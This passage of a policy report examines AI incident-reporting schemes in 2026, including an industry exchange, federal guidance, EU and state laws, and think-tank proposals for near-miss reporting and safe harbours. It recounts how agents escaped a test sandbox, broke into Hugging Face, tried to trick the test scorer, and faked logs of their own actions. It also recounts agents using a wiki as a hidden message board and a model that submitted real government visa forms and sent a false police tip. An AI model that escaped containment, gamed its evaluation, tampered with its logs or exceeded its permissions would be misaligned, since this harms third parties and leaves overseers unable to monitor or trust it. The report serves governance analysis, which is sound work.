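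Two disclosures in July 2026 provide a rough test of the agreement. On July 21, OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Anthropic published an account of similar incidents ten days later. Flores, the reader who commented on Accascina's article at CircleID, says Anthropic did not search its logs for such events until OpenAI's disclosure. If he is right, a public statement prompted the search, although both companies belonged to a private exchange. OpenAI may also have warned Anthropic privately, but outsiders could not know this.

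The government's own exchange is the least developed. An information sharing and analysis centre lets companies in one industry warn each other about attacks, and banks have had one since 1999. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre devoted to AI, which would spread warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure such as power and telecoms. The government does not appear to have opened it. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants and still listed incident information sharing as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.)

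### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance formed on July 27, six days after OpenAI's disclosure. Eight days later the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange for comment. Staff from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting, and one of those companies had been a victim of the best-known incident.

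Suppose a bank asks an AI agent to test the bank's own website, and the agent wanders into a supplier's database and copies customer records. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive, a bank that belonged to SAFE would have to take these steps:

- Tell the supplier as soon as possible.
- Notify customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data.
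- Send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
- Publish a preliminary account within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it.
- Describe its repairs within 90 days.

The bank would also keep the agent's instructions, a record of its actions, and details of the permissions and credentials it used. It would have to report even if its engineers believed the database was a simulation. Members would also report some near misses, and cases in which an agent keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects it has no permission.

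SAFE's analysts would then look for failures that recur across companies. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) suggests that SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings. For example, if five companies reported that agents had escaped through the same kind of network setting, SAFE could publish a test for that setting. A sixth company could then run the test without knowing who the five were.

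The draft is about security, so it leaves out many other failures. The false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police probably wouldn't qualify, because the model used a public form and exposed no confidential information. SAFE's deadlines also wouldn't have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic noticed the tip.

More than 120 organisations had joined the alliance by early August, including Amazon, Visa and BlackRock, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not. Their absence weakens the proposal considerably, since they build many of the most capable agents. Victims can still join and report incidents involving those agents, so Hugging Face could report an intrusion by an OpenAI model even if OpenAI stayed out. Hugging Face would know what the model did on Hugging Face's servers, but not why the model left the test.

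In September the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so the exchange had probably received no reports. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But supporting a draft requires almost nothing of a company. In March 2023 the seven largest freight railways all promised to join C3RS, and more than three years later only one was on the list of members.

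#### Reports without a safe harbour

SAFE promises its members confidentiality, but the draft has no formal safe harbour. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". The supplier in the bank example could therefore sue, and its lawyers could demand the records that the bank had kept for SAFE. Those records would be more useful to the supplier if the bank had documented the failure thoroughly.

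People disagree about how much this would deter companies. In Bloomberg Government's article on a federal database, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says that reporting could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society argues that a well-designed system reduces the risk, because a company that learned from reported incidents and made improvements can show that it acted reasonably. Both could be right, since the record would help a company that made prompt repairs and hurt one that had three similar reports and repaired nothing. Companies that expect to fix their problems therefore have more reason to join, and SAFE might receive the fewest reports from careless companies.

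The alliance's comparison with aviation leaves out part of the difficulty. The Linux Foundation presents NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model and describes it as a way to analyse accidents, but the system's protections exclude accidents. Justin Boitano of Nvidia says the software that surrounds an agent and records its actions is like a flight recorder. Flight recorders are used mainly to investigate accidents, whereas NASA's system depends on pilots to explain mistakes that often did no damage.

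SAFE would ask companies to submit both harmful incidents and near misses to one body. When an agent breaks into another company's servers, it has already harmed someone, so the break-in is closer to an aviation accident than to Accascina's brief wrong turn into restricted airspace. The NASA model suits near misses better. A separate process for near misses would let members report the cases that carry the least legal risk without having to publish an account within 30 days.

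### Whether industry should run the exchange

Accascina, the pilot who reported his own mistake to NASA, has a different objection. He argues that NASA's system works because reports go to a public body with no power to punish and no commercial interest. SAFE has no such body. Its participating organisations would be at the centre, and governments could attend only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina, who used to work for the United Nations Development Programme, also notes that the draft gives no role to any international public institution.

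Accascina thinks this matters because whoever runs SAFE will decide what counts as an incident and which lessons become public. He cites the internet's address system as a precedent. In 1998 the American government began handing coordination of that system to a private-sector body, ICANN. Accascina considers industry leadership a reasonable choice but says the organisers wrongly assumed they could add international legitimacy later. Gaining that legitimacy took until 2016, when the American government gave up its remaining role.

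Accascina wants public institutions such as the OECD to help define SAFE's categories and distribute its lessons, but he does not want governments to take over SAFE or read its confidential reports. He also wants countries outside the main AI markets included before the pilot phase ends. Lessons would be public by default, with narrow and temporary exceptions. The company involved could correct errors or point out dangers, but it could not decide alone whether publication was safe.

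Industry leadership has advantages, and Accascina accepts several of them. Companies have the logs and the engineers who understand them, and the alliance produced a draft within about a week of forming. A company may also speak more freely to an industry body than to a government that might prosecute it. The Linux Foundation proposes independent governance so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings.

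That promise will be important because some of the companies behind SAFE sell security products. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* introduces the proposal alongside a long list of members' security tools, many of them free. If SAFE recommended a control that one member supplied, competitors would want to know whether the evidence supported it. A public body would face less suspicion of favoring a supplier.

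A public body would not by itself solve the legal problem. NASA can offer pilots protection only because the FAA agreed to it. If NASA ran SAFE, the bank's supplier could still sue. Congress would have to limit the right to sue or make the reports privileged, and either step would disadvantage people and companies that an AI agent had harmed.

Publishing lessons also gives companies less reason to join. A company can read SAFE's recommendations and fix its own systems without sending a report, just as any railway can read the public C3RS database. SAFE could give members earlier warnings or more detailed advice, but the larger that advantage, the more often outsiders would repeat mistakes that members already understood.

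### Reporting to the federal government

In October 2026, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued guidance with ten voluntary practices, three of which deal with reporting. Hoefer says the guidance creates channels for companies to report incidents and near misses to the three agencies. The agencies also ask companies to preserve evidence and analyse the root cause, so a report could explain much more than a news story can.

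*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) connects the guidance to that summer's escapes from test environments. Many researchers at AI companies told reporters that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. If so, better monitoring could matter more than willingness to report. The guidance warns companies against relying only on other AI systems to supervise their agents, and advises them to give outsiders a way to report incidents. The Philadelphia police could have used such a channel, but only if they had realised that an AI had written the tip.

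The federal categories differ from SAFE's. The agencies count unauthorised contact with outsiders and unauthorised payments as control incidents, so the Philadelphia tip probably fits their definition better than it fits SAFE's categories. But the agencies exclude actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. Suppose an agent reads instructions that a hacker hid on a web page and, as a direct result, breaks into a supplier's network. A SAFE member would have to report the break-in, but the agencies would treat it as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, to which other reporting rules may apply.

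A White House task force is designing another reporting process. Hoefer reports that in mid-October the task force assigned this work to Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, and that the process would also cover hacks and jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's restrictions. A company could then have to decide whether to report an event to SAFE, the agencies' channel, the task force's process, or all three. Some overlap is useful. For example, air traffic staff added details to other people's reports of wildlife strikes. However, the recipients would need to share records and recognise duplicates.

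The agencies' guidance cannot shield a company from lawsuits, because only a law can do that. Companies would also be reporting to agencies of the same government that can investigate them. NIST is not a regulator, but the NSA is an intelligence agency and CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. The guidance is also new, and no published data show how many companies have used the channel.

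Congress has considered a more permanent system several times. In May 2024 two senators introduced the Secure AI Act, which would have created a public database of AI safety and security incidents. That September a House committee approved a bill that would have required only a report on establishing one. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended.

In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto proposes a voluntary reporting hub at NIST. Developers, researchers, whistleblowers and people harmed by AI could submit reports and choose to reveal their names only to the hub's staff. Congress would pass a law guaranteeing confidentiality and protecting employees from retaliation. The hub would come closer to NASA's role than SAFE does, because NIST is a public body that already runs a database of software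 flaws and does not regulate AI companies. It would also accept reports of discrimination and other harms unrelated to security. Robusto does not propose immunity for the companies.

H.R. 9333, introduced in June 2026, is the latest attempt to set up federal reporting of AI incidents. McGregor says that the bill would do this with voluntary measures as the first step, and would define many terms, including "vulnerability", "hazard", "accident" and "misuse". Shared definitions would make it possible to compare reports from different companies, but wouldn't give companies a reason to submit them. The bill does not appear to have advanced since it was introduced.

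### Why security reports are easier to exchange

MITRE also runs a public catalogue of software flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which it started in 1999. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser usually tells the browser's maker privately. The maker writes a fix, and the flaw then appears in the catalogue under its own number, so every customer can check whether they have installed the fix.

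A CVE entry describes a hazard, a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. It doesn't show that anyone exploited the flaw or suffered a loss, so it gives a person suing the maker only part of a case. A report that a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide gives the family's lawyers much more, because it describes harm that occurred.

The benefits also return to the company more quickly. If two banks use the same software and one reports an attack, the other can block it that afternoon, and next month the second bank may warn the first. Each can blame the attacker. Secrecy is less valuable because the hackers already know about the flaw. Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, told Bloomberg Government that when a company hides a breach, the attackers may be the only ones who know. By contrast, the maker of a biased hiring tool may be the only party that knows about the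 bias, and publishing it mostly helps the rejected applicants.

Agent incidents only partly fit this pattern. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was responsible for the intruder. A company in that position has no outside attacker to blame, and by reporting the incident it identifies itself to the victim as the party to sue. The alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing, which developed mainly among victims. That habit may carry over better to companies whose agents were attacked than to companies whose agents did the attacking.

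Fixes for AI models are also harder to share than fixes for ordinary software, such as a browser, whose maker can correct a faulty line of code and send everyone the same update. An AI developer may not know why a model failed to follow its instructions, and training it to behave better in one situation may not help in another. But engineers at other companies can copy many of the controls around a model, such as limits on its network access, so reports about those controls are probably the easiest for them to use.

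McGregor wants governments to begin with security, but warns that security and safety specialists have different priorities and methods, and that forcing one group's rules on the other slows adoption. The warning cites McGregor's work with Kathrin Grosse for the OECD. Success with security reports would therefore be weak evidence that companies will report discrimination or false medical records.

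### Competition law

Exchanges among rivals also raise a concern under American competition law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, because companies that swap information can end up coordinating their business decisions. Suppose company A tells company B that its agent escaped through a badly configured network. B can check its own network, and both companies' customers are safer. If A adds that it will delay its next model until March because of the escape, B learns that it can delay too without losing customers to A. The second message could get both companies into legal trouble, particularly if B replied that it would wait as well.

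US competition law poses fairly little risk to companies that share security information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, because such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted companies from competition law when they exchange signs of an attack or ways to defend against one.

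That exemption may not last. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that a stopgap measure keeps the Act's liability protections in place only until December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them to 2035. If the Act lapsed, cautious lawyers would have less to rely on, though sharing would not automatically become illegal. The exemption is also too narrow to cover many AI incidents, such as a transcription tool inventing a patient's drug use, because they are not signs of a cyberattack.

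Even so, competition law seems to be a modest obstacle to exchanging incident reports. Six rivals signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, and banks have shared warnings for more than 25 years. The risk is greater when companies act together on what they learn. For instance, if SAFE's members agreed to boycott any supplier that lacked a recommended control, the supplier could sue. An independent recipient can remove launch dates and customers' names from reports and let each company decide how to respond. Competition law is an even weaker reason for a company not to report to NIST, because the company's rivals don't see a confidential report to a government agency.

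## Reporting duties on AI developers and the agent incidents of 2026

Participation in SAFE and the federal agencies' reporting channel is voluntary, but the European Union, China and three American states require some AI developers to report incidents. These duties had their first serious test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from several companies got into other organisations' systems.

### What each law requires

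| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What is published | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication | August 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
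| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities | No routine publication | December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary | January 1, 2026 |
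| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office | Unclear | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities | Unclear | Start of 2027 |
| China, generative AI measures | Providers of public generative AI services | Illegal content or illegal use | No fixed number of days | The responsible authorities | No routine publication | August 2023 |

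Both EU duties depend on the same definition. A "serious incident", as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

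This definition leaves out near misses. DLA Piper adds that the Act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all. For example, if an agent copies a company's private files but deletes nothing, lawyers could dispute whether that is serious harm to property.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could deal with companies only informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office gained formal powers on August 2, 2026. Providers of older models generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed.

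The EU has delayed Article 73 but not Article 55. In July 2026 it moved the main duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 (Hennis, 2026, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*). From December 2027, organisations that use such systems will also have to report serious incidents. A bank that finds one in its credit-scoring software will have to tell the software's maker first, then the authorities. If it cannot reach the maker, it will have to file the report itself.

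California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold for the EU's strictest duties, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, so a company with $10 billion in sales could be fined up to $300 million.

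Members of the public can also report to California's emergency office. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office can share them, possibly redacted, with the legislature and the governor (CalMatters, 2025). *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* adds that the office can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own. That would spare companies from filing twice, but no federal law yet sets such a standard.

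Large developers must also send California a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state could learn from a summary that a company considers its test environments weak. But because the summaries cover risk assessments, a company could file all of them on time without describing any escapes.

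As of July 2025, Wei and Heim had found mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI only in China and the EU. China's 2023 measures mostly concern what a model produces. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and inform the authorities. A break-in by an agent to another company's servers would fit this duty poorly, although China's separate rules on cybersecurity incidents might apply.

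### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach, and when

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials, internal data and private code. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

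| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 8–13 | The main attack takes place, reaching its height from July 11 |
| July 13–16 | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes an account and says it has told law enforcement |
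| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | Another OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report, alongside an outside analysis |

The victim therefore detected the breach, stopped it and announced it publicly before the developer knew that its models were involved. OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its statement left out that the July 19 alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. On the same day, agents were also breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If the agents had been more careful inside OpenAI's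 network, the company might have taken longer to connect them with Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had the opposite problem. It could reconstruct more than 17,000 actions from its logs, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did not know which model had carried them out. It first tried to study the logs with commercial models, but they refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on its own machines.

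The breach has an unusually full public record. The AI Incident Database lists responses from both companies, which is rare there. The full record is partly luck, because an organisation with a weaker security team might not have noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI might then have been the only party able to report it.

### Why California did not require a report

On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, meaning harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

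The evaluation argument seems weaker than the argument about harm. According to Mission Local, SB 53 also covers dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside an evaluation, and some of OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so the faking was arguably not part of the evaluation. The state would probably still have to show that the deception made a catastrophe more likely, which would be difficult.

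A spokesperson for the emergency office said that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit is sensible, because the state would learn little about the dangers of AI from a stolen laptop at OpenAI. But the office's statement also covers an event in which a company lost control of its own agents for days. If California wants warning before a catastrophe, it needs reports of such events even when nobody gets hurt.

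State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI had opposed it, but after the breach its leaders publicly called for strengthening SB 53.

The new laws in New York and Illinois would not have helped. They shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that they define a reportable incident in essentially the same way as California, and concludes that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

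Because the reports are confidential, nobody outside the emergency office can easily tell whether companies have had no critical safety incidents or have not reported them. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### Why OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, though it may not have had to. Nobody died, and the breach did not disrupt critical infrastructure. Fischer and Presta note that the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and that the model that did most of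 the work in the breach was an internal prototype.

OpenAI had several reasons to report anyway. It had signed the Code of Practice, and the AI Office was about to gain the power to fine it. The Commission assures companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Perhaps most importantly, Hugging Face had already made the breach public, so OpenAI had little left to keep secret.

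The timing of OpenAI's notice is uncertain. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official saying on July 31 that both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. The article appears on an obscure website, so it is weak evidence. If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of learning that its agents were responsible.

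OpenAI seems to have been less forthcoming about smaller incidents. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI says the agents used the site for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, the event was almost certainly not a serious incident.

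Agents had also used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this on September 5, after Reuters reported it. Sources disagree about whether OpenAI then filed a report about the wiki with the EU. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, says it did, but Euractiv says it did not. Euractiv is probably right, because it published later and had been in direct contact with the Commission. Hennis may have been describing OpenAI's report about Hugging Face.

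Hennis also points out that the Code of Practice asks companies to consider near misses when they reassess their risks, although the Act never mentions near misses. A signatory might therefore have a useful internal record of its near misses but no duty to send it to anyone, so the AI Office would have to know enough to ask for it.

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also set up channels for whistleblowers, for complaints, and for companies that build products on other developers' models. An employee who knew about an unreported incident could now report it to the AI Office without a journalist's help.

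In October the European Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

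Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes this as an investigation and notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The information requests are an early step, and the office could later evaluate models, remove them from the market or impose fines, but it has not announced any of these. Even so, the European duty has achieved more than the Californian one, because the EU received a report, found it inadequate and had the power to demand more.

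### Three delays

In October, Anthropic disclosed a different kind of incident. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete applications this way in May and August, according to Hoefer. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

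The false murder tip to the Philadelphia police was part of the same disclosure. Hoefer uses it to show that a single reporting deadline can obscure an incident's separate timelines. A company first has to notice what happened, then tell those affected, then tell the public.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notification | Notification to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 9 days (July 11–20) | 1 day | Same day |
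| Anthropic's false police tip | 72 days (July 18–September 28) | 9 days | 2 days |

(The first row starts at the height of the attack and measures when OpenAI, not Hugging Face, detected it.)

Reporting deadlines usually limit only the time between detection and notification. Anthropic took 83 days to publicly disclose the false tip, including 72 days before it noticed the problem. A law requiring it to tell the police on the day it found the tip would have shortened the total by only nine days, or 11%, while better monitoring could have saved far more time.

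The start of a reporting period can also be hard to determine. OpenAI's staff received the alert about suspicious agents on June 27 but did not stop the test. If a 15-day period had started then, it would have ended on July 12, in the middle of the attack. OpenAI could reasonably reply that on June 27 it knew only of agents moving around its own network. Tesla and NHTSA similarly disagree over when a company has "notice" of a crash.

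In other cases, a company knew about an incident but delayed reporting it. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting for its investigation to end. A 72-hour deadline would have helped here if the law accepted an incomplete first report and required an update later.

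Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and did so only because The Wall Street Journal had asked for comment. None of the laws in the table would necessarily have prevented this delay, since they require companies to tell an authority rather than the public. Publishing before the victim has fixed the vulnerability that the agents used can also do harm, so it makes sense to notify the victim first.

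The visa forms are harder to measure against these reporting deadlines. The first applications date from May, and Anthropic published the episode more than four months later, on October 9. Outsiders cannot tell from those dates how long Anthropic was unaware of the forms and how long it spent investigating them.

### The White House demands immediate disclosure

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Taken literally, the demand is stricter than any of the state laws, because it has no threshold of death or injury and allows no time for investigation before disclosure.

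It also has less legal force than they do. Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. The task force did not identify a penalty for not reporting, and a company can report "immediately" only once it knows that something has happened.

At its first formal meeting, a few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael to design a reporting process, but it does not appear to have published one. Until it does, a company that wants to comply has to guess which events to report, whom to contact and what will happen to the information.

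Companies still have good reasons to take the demand seriously. In June the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so a company might well expect trouble if it ignored the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have also signed a White House accord that commits them to several layers of controls and audits. But this pressure depends on the administration's priorities, whereas a law would bind even companies the administration had stopped watching.

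### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, published proposals for better reporting laws on September 18. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It makes seven recommendations:

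1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by piloting safe harbours.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

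The second recommendation addresses the largest gap. California's exclusion for evaluations and the EU's focus on models already on the market rest on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous mainly once customers can use it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, as were the models behind Anthropic's visa forms. An internal test can be riskier than a public release because the developer may be using its most capable model with some safeguards turned off.

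Near misses, including escapes from test environments, could produce many more reports. If each took the two hours that NHTSA allows for a crash report, 1,000 reports would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. In practice they would take longer because someone has to reconstruct what each agent did. That would still be a modest amount of work for a frontier developer, but a small government office could easily fail to read all the reports. A regulator could ask for a short notice of each near miss and full details of only a few.

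OpenAI's breach shows why GovAI wants investigations to be independent. OpenAI voluntarily let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate and gave them about 1,300 transcripts. METR called this an excellent precedent. But OpenAI limited the inquiry to the 18 days ending on July 13, according to Mission Local. (Forlini gives a shorter period, July 7 to 13.) The inquiry therefore left out the escape that staff had noticed in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

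As a result, they could explain the agents' behaviour in detail but not why the company had allowed the test to continue after the June alert. Aviation accident investigators normally examine both. In its own report, OpenAI admits that earlier signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but the company decided how much to reveal about its own decisions.

Hugging Face spent days not knowing whom to call, and traceable agents would have helped. A developer could make its agents identify themselves with a label whenever they contact an outside website. Agents that are trying to hide might remove the label, so investigators would also need records that the agents cannot alter. The agents in this case put considerable effort into tampering with logs of their own actions, and a rule on preserving data does little to help investigators if the logs are already false.

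GovAI's last recommendation would bring AI closer to aviation and medicine, where a report can lead to a corrected chart or a product recall. The EU requires companies to report possible corrective measures but, according to GovAI, does not make them routinely share the lessons with other developers. A regulator would also need enough engineers to judge whether a repair had worked, for example by trying to break out of a test environment that a developer had promised to isolate better.

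### Safe harbour and its costs

GovAI's sixth recommendation, a safe harbour, is the most contentious because it gives up some accountability in exchange for information. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed liability safe harbours because developers may hold back facts that could hurt them in court. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggested that companies pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

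In the opening section's example, where two companies each lost 3 units by reporting, a deposit of 4 would make each company lose more by staying silent than by reporting. Unlike immunity, the deposit would not take any rights away from people harmed by the AI. But someone must be able to tell when a company has withheld a report, and regulators often cannot.

Opponents of a safe harbour can cite the state inquiries that followed the breach of Hugging Face. California's attorney general opened an investigation, Alabama's sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states told the company to preserve documents. A broad safe harbour could stop such inquiries, even though the public still does not know why OpenAI's staff let the test continue. It could also prevent a victim from recovering its losses, and a company that expected immunity might spend less on containing its agents.

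Fischer and Presta argue that companies are mostly not responsible when their agents hack someone, because the main American computer crime law requires proof of intentional access. If so, a safe harbour from criminal charges would give companies little they do not already have. Companies probably worry more about civil lawsuits and state investigations, but protecting them from those would harm victims and the public more than a criminal safe harbour would.

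The EU's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing is much weaker protection, because it does not stop a court or regulator from using the reported facts. Even with that assurance, OpenAI did not file a formal report on RubyGems. One case is little evidence of whether stronger protection would work, and no AI regulator appears to have tried it.

The waiver for American pilots excludes accidents. A similarly limited waiver for AI developers could protect prompt reports of near misses but not of break-ins that harmed someone. OpenAI could then have reported the June alert safely, but could still have been sued over the July breach. The protection would have helped only if the on-call staff had recognised the alert as a near miss. They had decided that the test could go on, so they may not have seen anything to report.

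A law could also protect the report but not the evidence behind it, as American law does for hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations. Hugging Face could still obtain the agents' logs in court, but not the engineers' candid analysis of what went wrong. Such a law would also need GovAI's rule on preserving data, because otherwise a company could delete the logs, submit a frank report and leave its victims with no evidence they could use. The pilot GovAI suggests seems sensible, because regulators could compare the number and quality of reports before and after the protection began, and end it if they learned little.

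### Reporting beyond frontier developers

All three American laws define whom they cover partly by how much computing was used to train a model. J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab think this misses much of the risk from agents. Their paper *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), which is mainly about New York's RAISE Act, argues that regulators should instead consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control.

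Their most worrying example does not involve a frontier developer. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available AI models, running on ordinary local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The company that released the model would not see such an attack, because the model would be running on other people's computers. The victims might have evidence, but a law aimed at frontier developers would not require them, or whoever set up the agent, to report the attack.

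Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, from the developer to the businesses that build and use agents. By early 2026, people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools. About half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could do things such as browse the web or control a computer. Many served financial and business operations. Even an agent built on a modest model could do a lot of damage if a company gave it access to the company's bank account.

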